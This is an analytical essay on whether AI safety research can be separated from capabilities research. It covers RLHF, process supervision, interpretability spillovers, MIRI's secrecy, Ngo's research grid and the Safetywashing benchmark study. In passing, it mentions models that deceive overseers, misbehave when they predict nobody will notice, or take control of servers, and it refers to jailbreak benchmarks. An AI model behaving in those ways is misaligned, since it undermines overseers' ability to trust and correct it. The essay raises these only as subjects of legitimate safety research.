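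How far this is true depends on what builds up during the delay. Public opinion can catch up quickly. Reuters reported a UBS estimate that ChatGPT reached 100 million monthly users two months after its launch. Chip factories and data centres take years to build, so low investment now leaves a shortage that even enthusiastic investors can't quickly fix later. Christiano claims only that these effects cancel most of the benefit of slower progress, and he doesn't calculate how much. The argument is also weaker for safety work that needs time rather than advanced models, such as theory or legislation. One commenter objected that it would be better still if people decided not to rush ahead once they had the systems, and that more capable AI would help reckless people as well as careful ones.

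Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, rejects more of Christiano's view. He argues that the fundamental danger is the power superintelligence would give people, including the power to create dangerous technologies, rather than the system escaping control. On this view, much alignment work speeds progress towards catastrophic capabilities, even when the researchers mean well. If he is right, extra months with advanced systems are worth less than Christiano thinks, because a perfectly obedient system could still help someone build a weapon.

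### Safety researchers and larger models

Christiano thinks RLHF is a weaker argument against the safety community's record than the fact that people motivated by safety helped train large language models at all. OpenAI's scaling work, which made language models much larger, took place within a safety team that Dario Amodei had started. A former colleague said the team wanted to forecast trends in AI so that people would take both AI and safety seriously, and Amodei confirmed this. An OpenAI employee reportedly said the team also needed larger models to apply RLHF to.

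The evidence about the researchers' motives is good because it comes largely from people who took part. It's also harder to argue in this case that someone else would have scaled up language models just as soon, since Google had at first decided not to do so aggressively. If this scaling work counts as safety research, its effect on capabilities is probably much larger than that of RLHF. Many people would say it doesn't count, because making a model larger isn't a safety technique, whatever the researchers hoped to learn from it.

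### Rewarding correct steps

Language models can reach the right answer by a wrong method, which will sooner or later produce a wrong answer. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI studied a remedy called process supervision. It trains a reward model on whether each step of a solution is correct, whereas outcome supervision trains it on whether the final answer is right. The safety argument for process supervision is that it rewards reasoning that people have endorsed and can follow more easily. With outcome supervision, a model may learn to reach high-scoring results by means that nobody would approve of.

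People labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to mathematics problems, and the researchers used these labels to fine-tune GPT-4 as a reward model. It estimates the probability pᵢ that each step i is correct, and multiplies the estimates to score the whole solution:

score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

A solution with ten steps that each get 0.99 scores about 0.90. If one step gets 0.1 instead, the score falls to about 0.09. The researchers had another model write up to 1,860 solutions to each test problem and used the reward model to choose one. The chosen solution had the right final answer for 78.2% of 500 problems from MATH, a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems.

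The gain from process supervision held up on recent science and mathematics exams that were too new to have been in the pretraining data. Choosing among 100 attempts at each question, the reward model trained with process supervision picked a correct answer 72.9% of the time, against 63.8% for the one trained with outcome supervision. Taking the most common answer, with no reward model, gave 61.3%.

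Lightman and colleagues deliberately left the model that wrote the solutions unchanged. The reward model only helps pick out its correct solutions. If a model solves a problem 2% of the time, about 37 of its 1,860 solutions will be correct, and a good reward model can find one. Whether this adds a capability or only elicits one depends again on how many attempts the definition allows.

The large-scale comparison between the two methods wasn't quite fair, as Lightman and colleagues acknowledge, because they trained the two reward models on different sets of solutions. They therefore repeated it with smaller models on identical data, using their large reward model in place of human labellers, and process supervision again did better. Jonathan Uesato and colleagues had earlier compared the two methods on easier problems and found similar error rates. Lightman and colleagues attribute the difference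 between the two studies to the amount of supervision. In their small-scale experiments, process supervision did better at every amount of data they tried, but the trend suggested that a little of it does about as well as a lot of outcome supervision. This fits the earlier result, in which process supervision had needed less data.

"Let's Verify Step by Step" reports a "negative alignment tax", meaning that the safer method, process supervision, also performed better. The researchers hope this will encourage developers to adopt the method, but caution that the result may not hold outside mathematics. They graded the chosen solutions by their final answers, so they measured the gain in capability but offer only arguments for the gain in alignment.

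Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, became common in the following years, but it isn't clear how much this paper contributed to them. OpenAI published the labels for anyone to use, and the paper calls reinforcement learning on the solution-writing model "a natural next step", but neither fact establishes that later models used process supervision. The reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards that Yue and colleagues studied rewards only the final answer, so it is a form of outcome supervision, the method that did worse here. The paper could still have influenced later work more loosely, by showing how much a model gains when something reliable can pick out its good attempts. That would be a real spillover, but it would be hard to separate from the effect of other work on the same problem.

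### Critiques as training data

For scalable oversight, safety researchers also train models to write critiques that point out faults a human rater might miss. Developers could use the same models to find mistakes in their training data, and a model trained on the corrected data should be more capable. *Capabilities ∩ alignment research* raises a similar possibility for Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of having a model criticise and revise its own answers. The method has helped with safety, and the post asks what it would take for it to improve the quality of answers in general.

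The same OpenAI paper contains a little evidence that critique work has gone into a more capable model. Before training their reward models, Lightman and colleagues trained GPT-4 on about 1.5 billion tokens (short pieces of text) of mathematical material to improve its mathematical reasoning. The largest component, about 500 million tokens, was what they call "critiques grading data". They don't report how much it contributed, so the experiment doesn't show whether it helped. The critiques probably don't explain why process supervision performed better, because it also did so in the smaller models, which weren't trained on them. However, the large reward model that labelled the smaller models' data had been trained on the critiques.

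### Understanding models from the inside

Interpretability researchers try to work out how a neural network produces its outputs. Many do this for safety, hoping to catch a model that behaves well for the wrong reasons. Critics had long worried that a better understanding of networks would also help people design better ones. The forum post *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* presents Hungry Hungry Hippos (H3), an architecture from December 2022, as the first real example of this that its author knew of.

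H3 is designed to process long texts with less computation. Transformers use attention, which compares every word with every other, so a text ten times as long needs about a hundred times as much computation. H3 replaces most of the attention with a state space model, which processes the text in order and keeps a running summary. The computation this needs grows only slightly faster than the length of the text.

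H3's designers cited Anthropic's research on induction heads as an inspiration. An induction head is a part of a transformer that completes patterns. If "Mrs Dalloway" has already appeared in a text, the induction head makes "Dalloway" more likely the next time "Mrs" comes up. Anthropic's researchers found that when they altered a network so that induction heads formed at a different point in training, the improvement in its ability to learn from its input text shifted too. For larger models, they called their evidence circumstantial. The finding is still useful to anyone trying to replace attention, because it identifies something a replacement has to be able to do.

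This case is better documented than most alleged spillovers because the designers acknowledged using the research. They might have succeeded without it, though, and a single new architecture does not show a measurable effect on the most capable models.

A comment on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* compares Anthropic's interpretability work with activation additions, a way of steering a model's behaviour by adding a chosen pattern of numbers to its internal activity while it runs. The commenter knew of no other new alignment method that had come out of interpretability, whereas several capabilities papers had drawn on Anthropic's work. The commenter suggests this is because the steering researchers set out only to understand a model's values, while Anthropic set out to understand transformers in general. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on a handful of papers from the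 early 2020s. A developer could also use steering for purposes other than safety, such as making a model more persistent or more persuasive.

### MIRI's secrecy

If general understanding is the riskiest kind to share, theorists have the most reason to withhold their results. In November 2018 MIRI announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that results would stay inside the institute unless someone decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit. Nate Soares explained the policy with two comparisons in *2018 Update* (2018).

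Soares compares MIRI's insights with interval arithmetic, in which a computer calculates with a lower and an upper bound instead of a single number. The square root of a number between 3.9 and 4.1, for example, lies between about 1.97 and 2.03. The method guarantees a limit on the error, but it doesn't make anything faster. If MIRI's insights were like this, Soares would want to spread them as widely as possible. His other comparison is with probability theory. It can't recognise a cat in a photograph, and a programmer can build a system that does so without thinking much about probability theory, but researchers relied on it to discover machine learning. Publishing insights of this kind might do harm, and Soares thought it very hard to predict what others might make of an idea five or ten years later.

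He noted that this concern matters less if powerful AI arrives soon, because theory would then have little time to affect how people build it. MIRI's staff disagreed about the timing, and he didn't want a policy that was safe only if it arrived soon.

Secrecy had purposes besides preventing spillovers. Researchers who worried about the consequences of an idea had been avoiding whole areas of thought, and reported thinking more freely at closed retreats where they knew nothing would get out. Soares also wanted them to spend less time explaining half-finished ideas. He expected substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit, raise money and get useful criticism, and researchers elsewhere working on the same problems would lose a collaborator.

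The policy is evidence that MIRI feared a spillover, not that one had taken place, and the reception of its published work suggests that none had. MIRI had worried that logical induction, a theory of how to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, might be dangerous, and checked it carefully before release. Two years later, machine-learning researchers weren't using it, as Soares himself observed. This doesn't prove the fear wrong, because he was thinking of longer-term effects. Outsiders can't judge the policy by its results, because they haven't seen whatever insights it kept from capabilities researchers.

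### What capabilities research has done for safety

Most of the research in these cases would have been impossible without earlier advances in capabilities. Christiano's 2017 prototype ran on an older kind of network and didn't look promising. The transformer came from Google researchers working on language, and Alec Radford introduced generative pretraining at OpenAI independently of alignment work, according to a reply to *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. These two advances made RLHF on language models practical. The follow-up methods that had disappointed Christiano's team on GPT-3 also seem to have started working on later models.

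Process supervision depended on a strong model too. To get the most from their human labellers, Lightman and colleagues showed them wrong solutions that the current reward model rated highly. In their small-scale tests, this made each label about 2.6 times as useful. They also used their large reward model in place of human labellers to run comparisons that would otherwise have cost too much.

Models that follow instructions in ordinary language let safety researchers try ideas more quickly. To get GPT-3 to critique an argument, researchers had to arrange the text carefully or train the model on examples. With an instruction-following model, they can just ask for a critique. Part of that ability came from RLHF, so safety researchers were benefiting from something their own field had helped to produce. Christiano's team had also discussed the possibility that future models would predict human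 judgements well enough to make new ratings unnecessary. Progress in capabilities would then have solved the problem of expensive human feedback, which was one of the problems RLHF research set out to solve.

Some safety experiments require a model capable enough to be worth worrying about. Christiano wants researchers to build small, controlled examples of agents that turn on their overseers. One commenter objected that the most informative examples would have some of the same skills as a future dangerous system, so building them would directly advance capabilities. Researchers can avoid some of this by studying such agents only after ordinary capabilities research has produced them, but by then companies may already be selling them.

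## Can research be sorted by its aim, its effects or its method?

A researcher who trains a small model to deceive people, in order to learn how to catch such models, has a safety aim but produces a model that is better at deception. Whether this is alignment research depends on whether we judge it by its aim, its effects or its method. Researchers have proposed rules based on each. Others would sort research by whether companies are likely to do it anyway, or would drop the labels "capabilities" and "alignment".

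Several of these proposals come from Richard Ngo's August 2024 essay *Defining alignment research* and the discussion beneath it. Ngo thinks the terms "alignment" and "capabilities" describe AI systems well but cause confusion when people apply them to research.

### Sorting by aim

A commenter on Ngo's essay proposed classifying research by its goals. Under this definition, alignment research aims primarily to make AIs aligned, and capabilities research aims primarily to make them more capable. The commenter argued that this is easy to apply because people usually state their motives, and because researchers can judge their own motives much better than the long-term effects of their work.

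Commenters raised two counterexamples to sorting research by its aim. First, many interpretability researchers just want to understand how neural networks work. People in the field tend to expect this work to help alignment more than capabilities, but it isn't alignment research under this rule because helping alignment isn't the researchers' goal. Second, someone might design a training run for a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) to study the model for alignment. The rule counts this as alignment research, although the immediate result is a more capable model. The commenter who raised this case guessed that some of Anthropic's scaling team think this way.

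The reader accepted that research done purely out of curiosity is neither alignment nor capabilities, and called it basic science. Ngo then brought up the interpretability researcher Chris Olah, who he thinks has done more than almost anyone to benefit alignment. Ngo knows Olah and still can't tell whether his motives are 90% alignment and 10% curiosity or the reverse. He thought it would be very odd if someone could read all of Olah's interpretability work and not know whether he was an alignment researcher. He also feared that grants would go to people who express the right beliefs, and that a community that selects people for their beliefs would split into factions. Many great breakthroughs have also come from people, such as Darwin and Newton, who were simply fascinated by their subject.

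The reader replied that the definition was for persuading people to change what they work on, and that grantmakers should judge whether the proposed research looks useful for alignment. This limit is sensible, but funders then need another rule, and people disagree widely about which research is useful. For example, another commenter considered Olah's work close to irrelevant to alignment and, when asked, cited a detailed view of the problem rather than Olah's motives.

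### Sorting by effects

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, judge safety research by whether it improves the balance between safety and general capabilities, such as accuracy on typical tasks, reasoning, and making good sequences of decisions. A more intelligent system may avoid mistakes, but it may also do more damage if it has bad aims or someone misuses it, so when a safety method also makes a model more intelligent, its total effect on safety is unclear. Hendrycks and Mazeika call the gain in intelligence a "capabilities externality".

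They apply this to truthfulness, which they divide into accuracy, calibration (having the right degree of confidence) and honesty. Better accuracy clearly advances general capabilities, so they advise researchers who want a clear gain in safety to work on calibration or honesty. They are also wary of training on users' preferences, and cite the InstructGPT paper as an example. Users prefer smarter models, so a model that learns what users like in summaries or code may mostly be learning to be smarter. They suggest instead modelling lasting human values, such as friendship and knowledge.

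To apply the rule, researchers measure how a method changes a safety score and a general ability score. Hendrycks and Mazeika also provide a questionnaire on which researchers state how their work might speed up progress on general capabilities and whether it helps with any of a long list of goals. The list includes reasoning, efficiency, helpfulness and "executing clear instructions", so much of what others call intent alignment would count against a project.

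The rule also has several versions, which can give different answers. Suppose a model scores 40 on a safety test and 80 on a test of general ability. One method raises both scores by 20 points, to 60 and 100, which improves the ratio of safety to capability from 0.5 to 0.6. A second method raises only the safety score, to 44, which improves the ratio to 0.55. The first method does better if we compare ratios, but only the second avoids an externality, because it leaves general ability unchanged. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend improving the balance, or "so to speak" the ratio, and suggest that researchers who want to be more cautious avoid externalities. Neither of these versions is very meaningful unless the two scores measure what their names suggest, and checking whether they do is a separate statistical problem.

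The cautious version tends to favour methods that companies have little reason to use. In one completed questionnaire, Hendrycks and Mazeika assess adversarial training, which trains an image classifier on pictures that an adversary has altered to fool it. This makes the classifier harder to fool, but also less accurate on ordinary pictures and considerably more expensive to train. They conclude that the method improves the balance between safety and capabilities, and acknowledge that most real image classifiers don't use it. Lightman and colleagues, by contrast, hoped that developers would adopt process supervision because it also improved performance, but under the cautious version that improvement is a drawback.

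*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) makes the effects rule a condition for funding. It describes capability and alignment as "not canonically distinguishable" and proposes a fund that pays only for projects whose measured correlation with general capabilities is below a set threshold. But a new project has no results to correlate, so the fund would have to rely on results from earlier work of the same kind.

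### Ngo's objections to sorting by effects

Ngo objects that the effects of research are very difficult to predict, because great research often connects subjects in ways that nobody sees until late. Physicists who studied the motions of the stars arrived at laws that also govern objects on Earth, and he expects big discoveries about neural networks to be just as widely useful. Besides documented spillovers such as RLHF, he gives the example of research on eliciting latent knowledge, which tries to extract knowledge hidden inside a model. The same techniques might let people extract knowledge about proteins from AlphaFold, a model that predicts protein structures.

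Measuring results, as Hendrycks and Mazeika propose, only partly answers this objection. It can show whether a method raised the scores of the models researchers tried it on, but a discovery about how networks work may not change any model at first. Anthropic's discovery of induction heads raised no benchmark score by itself, but the designers of H3 later drew on it. Hendrycks and Mazeika's questionnaire does include a question about such consequences, but answering it again requires researchers to predict.

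He also objects that alignment researchers disagree about which effects are good. The harder people think alignment is, the more of the existing research they consider useless or harmful. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, thinks most of it is useless or harmful, whereas Christiano has defended work on RLHF.

Ngo also argues that, for people concerned about human-level AI, most machine-learning research is neither alignment nor capabilities. It improves performance in a narrow area and is unlikely to help much elsewhere. He calls this applications research, and thinks it makes some comparisons between the numbers of alignment and capabilities researchers very misleading. For example, a researcher who tunes a small network to sort one company's invoices shouldn't count as a capabilities researcher. This is a good objection to having only two categories, but a weaker one to the effects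 rule, because such work can be classified as having almost no effect on either side.

### Sorting by method

Ngo doubts that we can classify projects one by one by their effects, so he proposes looking for features that tend to make research useful for alignment. One is a focus on the worst case. Most machine-learning research tries to improve models' average performance, while alignment researchers want to prevent the worst misbehaviour, which may be very rare and may happen mainly when a model predicts that nobody will notice. Ngo compares this with computer security. Ideally, all software engineers would build secure systems, but in practice security takes different skills and seldom happens unless a team makes it a priority. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws the same contrast, and points out that a score of 99.9% is less informative about safety than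 the 0.1% of cases that failed.

The other feature is a scientific approach, especially one aimed at understanding a model's internal reasoning ("cognition") rather than its behaviour. Scientists want to know how things work, while engineers mainly want to make them work. But Ngo thinks this distinction isn't enough, because most scientific work on optimisers (the algorithms that adjust a network during training) will mainly help people design better optimisers. He therefore adds the distinction between cognition and behaviour, which he takes from psychology. In the mid-twentieth century, behaviourists such as B. F. Skinner held that scientists could study only behaviour, not mental states. Others found behaviour that this approach couldn't explain, such as people understanding sentences they had never heard before. Ngo thinks machine learning is at a similar stage, and that as models behave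 consistently across many tasks, it becomes harder to predict what they will do without studying their cognition.

He combines the two features in a grid. "Pessimistic-case" is an intermediate step between average and worst.

| | Average-case | Pessimistic-case | Worst-case |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Engineering** | Scaling | RLHF | Adversarial robustness |
| **Behaviourist science** | Optimisation science | Scalable oversight | AI control |
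| **Cognitivist science** | Concept-based interpretability | Mechanistic interpretability | Agent foundations |

AI control develops safeguards that should hold even if a model tries to get around them. Agent foundations is the mathematical theory of goal-directed systems that MIRI worked on. Ngo defines capabilities research as research close to the top-left corner and alignment research as research close to the bottom-right. Everything else falls on a spectrum between them.

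He admits the placements are subjective. Researchers have done plenty of rigorous science on adversarial examples, but he puts adversarial robustness under engineering because the best defences are still rather improvised. The grid also puts a lot of disputed work in the middle. Scalable oversight, adversarial robustness and concept-based interpretability are each two steps from both corners. RLHF and optimisation science are each only one step from scaling.

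Readers can place a paper on the grid without knowing its authors' aims or waiting to see its effects. But the grid is useful only if work near the bottom-right does tend to help alignment more, and Ngo supports this claim with analogies rather than a record of past results. H3 is slight evidence against the claim, since its designers drew on mechanistic interpretability. The grid also leaves out whether research can succeed. The reader who proposed sorting by aim saw no particular need for people to move from scalable oversight to agent foundations, and thought such a move might even be harmful. Ngo agreed that a project's place on the spectrum should also depend on how feasible it is.

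### Amendments to the grid

A review published with *Defining alignment research* accepts Ngo's general approach but changes both of his distinctions. The reviewer would replace the contrast between behaviour and cognition with one between surface findings and explanations of the underlying mechanism. A researcher can study an algorithm's internals without explaining them, for example by finding only that performance rises when some setting changes.

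The reviewer also prefers "robust" and "fragile" to "worst-case" and "average-case", partly because it isn't clear which situations we are supposed to average over. Fragile methods work when people can tolerate failures and fix the system after each one, but people need robust methods when even one failure would be unacceptable. For example, a company can repair a chatbot that gives bad recipes, but may not get the chance to repair a system that has taken control of the servers it runs on.

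One new distinction is between precise and vague research. The reviewer thinks that work has to become precise before it can be robust, but precision alone is not enough. Scaling laws, for example, can describe precisely how performance improves as models grow without explaining the mechanism. A second new distinction is between research that deals with the AI alone and research that also deals with the people it is supposed to serve. People are often confused about what they want, so the reviewer hopes for a theory of agents that covers both humans and AIs. Ngo's grid does not include this human side.

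The review concedes that robust, precise explanations of mechanisms help capabilities too. Its argument for preferring them is that surface findings and fragile methods are often enough to make AI more capable, but are unlikely to be enough to align it. This is the best reason in the discussion for sorting by method, because it doesn't require predicting what a particular project will lead to. Still, research can be necessary for alignment yet speed up capabilities more than alignment. MIRI worried about this when it decided to keep its theoretical results secret.

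### Would companies do it anyway?

Soares and Fallenstein preferred problems that ordinary AI research would leave alone. A forum user called TW123 proposes a more careful version of this idea, under which research deserves credit if it meets two conditions:

- It has a chance of reducing existential risk from AI, after allowing for harm such as bringing dangerous systems forward.
- Outside forces, such as the market, governments, public opinion and status in Silicon Valley, don't give people enough incentive to do it.

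The word "enough" matters because a rule that favoured only work nobody else was doing would require altruistic researchers to abandon a good project as soon as other altruists joined it. TW123 avoids this by leaving altruists' efforts out of the calculation. A company may also have some commercial reason to make its models honest but still do much less than the danger warrants.

A contributor to the forum discussion *Alignment and capabilities* frames the rule as excluding problems that will almost certainly get solved "by default". Some of these are straightforward and already have many people working on them. Others have to be solved before anyone can build powerful AI at all. The contributor thinks many problems remain, such as working out which rewards would make an AI honest and kind if it learned somewhat as the human brain does. Developers of game-playing systems such as DeepMind's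 AlphaStar work on making them win instead. The person who started the discussion objected that leading companies do try to make their chatbots honest and cooperative. The contributor replied that chatbots are a different kind of AI, and that the neglected problem for them is whether RLHF will keep working on much more capable models.

This rule splits RLHF research usefully. Work on making today's chatbots more pleasant would happen anyway, but research on how the training might fail on a system that understands its overseers could still be neglected. The rule's answers can change over time, though. In 2022, Hendrycks and Mazeika rated twelve safety problems for neglectedness on a scale of one to three. They gave the highest rating to honest AI and to making models averse to power, and the lowest to transparency, which includes interpretability. These were rough estimates that they expected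 to change.

Anyone who uses TW123's version also has to judge whether the research reduces existential risk, so they still have to predict its effects. The version adds a reason to ignore some research with good effects. If a company will fix a fault next month to please its customers, a charity gains little by paying someone to fix it this month.

### Dropping the labels

TW123 suspects that when people ask whether a laboratory's work is "real alignment", they often want to know whether its researchers are good people for doing it. If so, a better definition of alignment wouldn't settle the argument. Another participant in these discussions would drop the labels and list how each project affects different risks. Scalable oversight, for example, gives AI systems more accurate feedback, which makes them less likely to learn the wrong objective. It also makes them more commercially viable,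 which could bring forward misuse and arms races.

Sorting research by its effects takes in harms that the labels "capabilities" and "alignment" both miss. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that some current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, because a model that does exactly what people want will also do it for people who want to cause harm. The paper recommends that technical papers include a short assessment of misuse risks, and that researchers look for ways to prevent an AI takeover that don't give people such fine control over a system's behaviour. It doesn't conclude that they should give up on alignment.

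Listing the risks separately also helps with the disagreement Ngo describes among researchers over which effects are good. Two people might agree that a project halves one risk and slightly raises another, and see that they disagree only about which risk is larger. Listing the risks separately doesn't address his point that effects are hard to predict, since there are now several to predict. A funder still has to weigh the risks together to decide whether to accept the project.

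### Five projects under five rules

The table applies each rule to the same five kinds of research. Ngo didn't place tests for dangerous abilities on his grid, so that entry is a guess.

| Project | Aim | Effects | Method | Neglect | Separate risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Alignment for Christiano's early team, capabilities for a team that mainly wants a better product | Usually fails, because users prefer smarter models | One step from the capabilities corner | Passed in 2017; routine product work now fails | Fewer ignored instructions, but stronger products sooner and perhaps more deception |
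| Interpretability | Alignment, or neither if done out of curiosity | Passes unless it helps people build stronger models | Mechanistic work is close to the alignment corner; concept-based work is in the middle | Doubtful, given the low rating in 2022 | Better chance of catching deception, but possible help in designing networks |
| Scalable oversight | Alignment, if the goal is to supervise AI | Mixed, because better feedback also improves ability | The exact centre | Uncertain, since companies also need good feedback | Less risk of wrong objectives, but earlier misuse and arms races |
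| Tests for dangerous abilities | Safety, though they don't make a model aligned | Passes if the tests don't teach the ability or help others to | Probably worst-case behaviourist science, beside AI control | Partly neglected, since companies may test less than the danger calls for | Earlier warning of misuse and takeover, but a guide to what is possible |
| Faster optimisers | Capabilities | Fails | Close to the capabilities corner | Fails | Most risks arrive sooner |

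Sorting research by its aim, its effects or its method gives the same answer only for faster optimisers, and even there an unusual aim could change one of the answers. Hendrycks and Mazeika describe a project that made 25 text-based adventure games for testing whether AI agents behave morally. To run the experiments in a reasonable time, the researchers modified a software library so that GPT-2 could produce text more efficiently. Their purpose was safety, but the modification contributed to general capabilities. Hendrycks and Mazeika considered the contribution too small to matter because other tools already gave similar speed-ups, so they judged its effects partly by how neglected the work was.

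The rules classify RLHF differently partly because they apply to different dates. Someone could consistently believe that Christiano's team did alignment research, that this research also had a large effect on capabilities, and that a charity shouldn't pay for the same work today.

The rules conflict in a different way over mechanistic interpretability, which does well on the grid because of its subject but may fail the neglect rule because many people already work on it. These results are compatible, since a field can be valuable and still need another researcher less than some other field does. The conflict over curiosity is harder to resolve. If two people publish the same discovery, one out of curiosity and the other out of fear of AI, sorting by aim puts their papers in different categories, although every other rule treats the papers alike.

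Tests for dangerous abilities are hard to classify because "alignment" and "safety" don't mean the same thing. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) counts such tests as a large part of safety research. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) separates "forward alignment", which tries to make systems safe through training and design, from "backward alignment", which limits the harm from imperfectly aligned systems. It leaves safety evaluations out of its review of alignment techniques, though it considers them promising as a further layer of defence. By Christiano's definition, a test doesn't align a model, because it leaves the model's motives unchanged. But a test might lead a developer to cancel a dangerous launch, which is a good reason to fund such tests however they are classified.

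## Do safety benchmarks measure anything other than capability?

Anyone who sorts research by its effects needs a safety score and a capability score that measure different things. If a "safety" score rises whenever a developer trains a larger model, a company can report progress on safety without doing any safety research. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) was the first large attempt to find out which benchmarks allow this. Its co-authors include Hendrycks and Mazeika, who had proposed judging safety research by its balance of safety and capability. The term "safetywashing" here means presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety, whether or not anyone means to mislead.

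### How the study worked

The researchers took 26 chat models that anyone can download, the smallest with half a billion parameters and the largest with 180 billion. They collected each model's scores on twelve standard tests of ability, including school mathematics, medical exam questions and common-sense reasoning. They rescaled every test so that the models' scores had an average of 0 and a variance of 1, then combined the twelve into one number:

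capability score of model i = w₁·B(i,1) + w₂·B(i,2) + … + w₁₂·B(i,12)

B(i, j) is model i's rescaled score on test j. A standard technique called principal component analysis chooses the weights w that make the models' combined scores differ as much as possible. (The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise larger weights would always increase the differences.) The resulting combined score, called the first principal component, accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the chat models' scores. With twelve unrelated tests and so few models, it would account for less than a quarter. Models that do well on one of these tests therefore tend to do well on the others, and a single number is a fair summary of their scores.

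Next, they ranked the models by capability score, ranked them again by their score on a safety benchmark, and compared the two orders using Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6·Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If both lists rank four models in the same order except that the top two are swapped, Σd² is 2 and ρ is 0.8. Identical orders give 1, reversed orders give −1, and unrelated orders give a value near 0. Ren and colleagues report ρ as a percentage, so 0.8 becomes 80%. They reversed a benchmark's scale where necessary so that a higher score always means a safer model.

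For comparison, any two of their capability tests correlated at 67.5% on average. They treat anything below 40% as low.

| What the benchmark covers | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Giving answers people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Giving answers people prefer | Chatbot Arena | 62.1% |
| Recognising everyday moral considerations | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 81.2% |
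| Hard science questions for scalable oversight research | GPQA | 77.7% |
| Resisting jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's refusals) | Three kinds of attack | −28% to −43% |
| Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text adventure games | MACHIAVELLI | −49.9% |
| Not repeating the user's preferred answer | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | WMDP | −81% to −88% |

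Around half of the benchmarks examined correlated strongly with capability. The amount of computation used to train a model predicted many of the same scores about as well (79.8% for MT-Bench and 81.6% for ETHICS), so a developer could expect to raise them just by using more computation.

Ren and colleagues conclude that benchmarks of "alignment" with human preferences are very similar to capability benchmarks. This is a fair description of MT-Bench, in which another AI grades a model's answers to 80 multi-part questions. But MT-Bench comes closest to measuring what Jha and colleagues call task reliability, and it doesn't test whether a model that answers badly was trying to help. Its correlation with capability benchmarks is therefore a reason to distrust it as a measure of intent alignment, but doesn't show that intent alignment is itself a form of capability.

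Ren and colleagues' treatment of scalable oversight has a similar gap. GPQA's designers wanted questions hard enough for experiments in which people supervise an AI that knows more than they do. An unaided model's GPQA score measures how much science it knows, so its correlation with capability is unsurprising. To evaluate an oversight method, researchers would have to measure how much better people judge the answers with it than without it. Ren and colleagues reply that existing evaluations don't separate this improvement from general ability, which is a criticism of the evaluations more than of the research aim.

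Safety scores on WMDP, the weapons benchmark, have a strong negative correlation with capability. More capable models correctly answer more of its questions on biology, chemistry and hacking, and each correct answer lowers their safety score. In that sense, WMDP measures capability about as closely as ETHICS does. Ren and colleagues still consider it hard to use for safetywashing, because training a bigger model makes the score worse.

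### Knowing and doing

Ethics benchmarks differ in how their scores relate to capability. ETHICS tests whether a model can recognise the morally relevant features of a situation, and more capable models do better on it. MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test measure how a model tends to behave, and more capable models did worse on both. Ren and colleagues suggest that tests of knowledge may measure capability while tests of tendencies may not. This resembles the distinction between a system that can't do something and one that can but doesn't. If so, benchmark designers who want to measure something other than capability could follow a simple rule and test tendencies rather than knowledge.

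They then warn readers that such distinctions "should never be relied upon" without measurement. For example, TruthfulQA's 817 questions test a model's tendency to repeat popular falsehoods, yet scores on the multiple-choice version correlate with capability as closely as ETHICS scores do. When the models wrote their own answers and a judge marked only whether these were true, the correlation fell to 32.8%. It rose again to 72.9% when the answers also had to be informative, because a model could no longer do well by declining to comment.

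Ren and colleagues go further and call alignment theory a counterproductive guide to machine-learning research. They use the term to mean abstract argument about which research will make AI safe. For most of the fields they cover, they give plausible arguments on both sides, then show that only measurement could settle which benchmarks track capability. Their case is convincing about benchmarks, but it is a weak test of the theorists because the paper doesn't report any predictions that theorists made before seeing the data.

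### Two ways to score confidence

Calibration provides the clearest example of a safety measure that partly measures capability. A well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when its stated confidence is 70%. This matters for safety because people need to know when to trust an answer. A common measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the model's stated confidence and the outcome. A correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower scores are better.

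Take one model that is right 90% of the time and always claims 90% confidence, and another that is right 60% of the time and always claims 60%. Both are perfectly calibrated. Their Brier scores are

first model: 0.9 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.1 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.09

second model: 0.6 × (0.6 − 1)² + 0.4 × (0.6 − 0)² = 0.24

The difference comes entirely from accuracy. The Brier score is the sum of the squared calibration error, which is zero for both models, and a term called refinement. For a model that is right with probability p at a fixed level of confidence, refinement is p(1 − p), which shrinks as accuracy rises above 50%.

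A third model might also be right 90% of the time but report 99% confidence. Its Brier score is about 0.098, still far better than the 0.24 of the model that is right 60% of the time and reports 60% confidence. Someone choosing between these two by Brier score would pick the overconfident one and might call it better calibrated.

Real models behave as the formula predicts. On MMLU, a broad exam in many subjects, the Brier score's correlation with accuracy was 95.5%, compared with 20.1% for root-mean-square calibration error, which leaves out the refinement term. The figures for image classifiers were nearly the same. On two other language tests, calibration error correlated somewhat more with accuracy, at 47.9% and 38.6%, so removing the refinement term doesn't guarantee independence from accuracy.

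### What a correlation between models can show

These correlations describe a collection of models, but people can easily misread them as statements about research methods. Suppose five models score 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90 on an honesty test, in the same order as their capability. The correlation is 100%. If a new training method then adds five points to every model's honesty score without changing their other abilities, the correlation is still 100%. A high correlation therefore shows that developers could raise a score by making models more capable, but not that a particular method did so.

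As Ren and colleagues acknowledge, a low correlation with capability doesn't show that a benchmark is good, either. One that scored models at random would probably pass their test.

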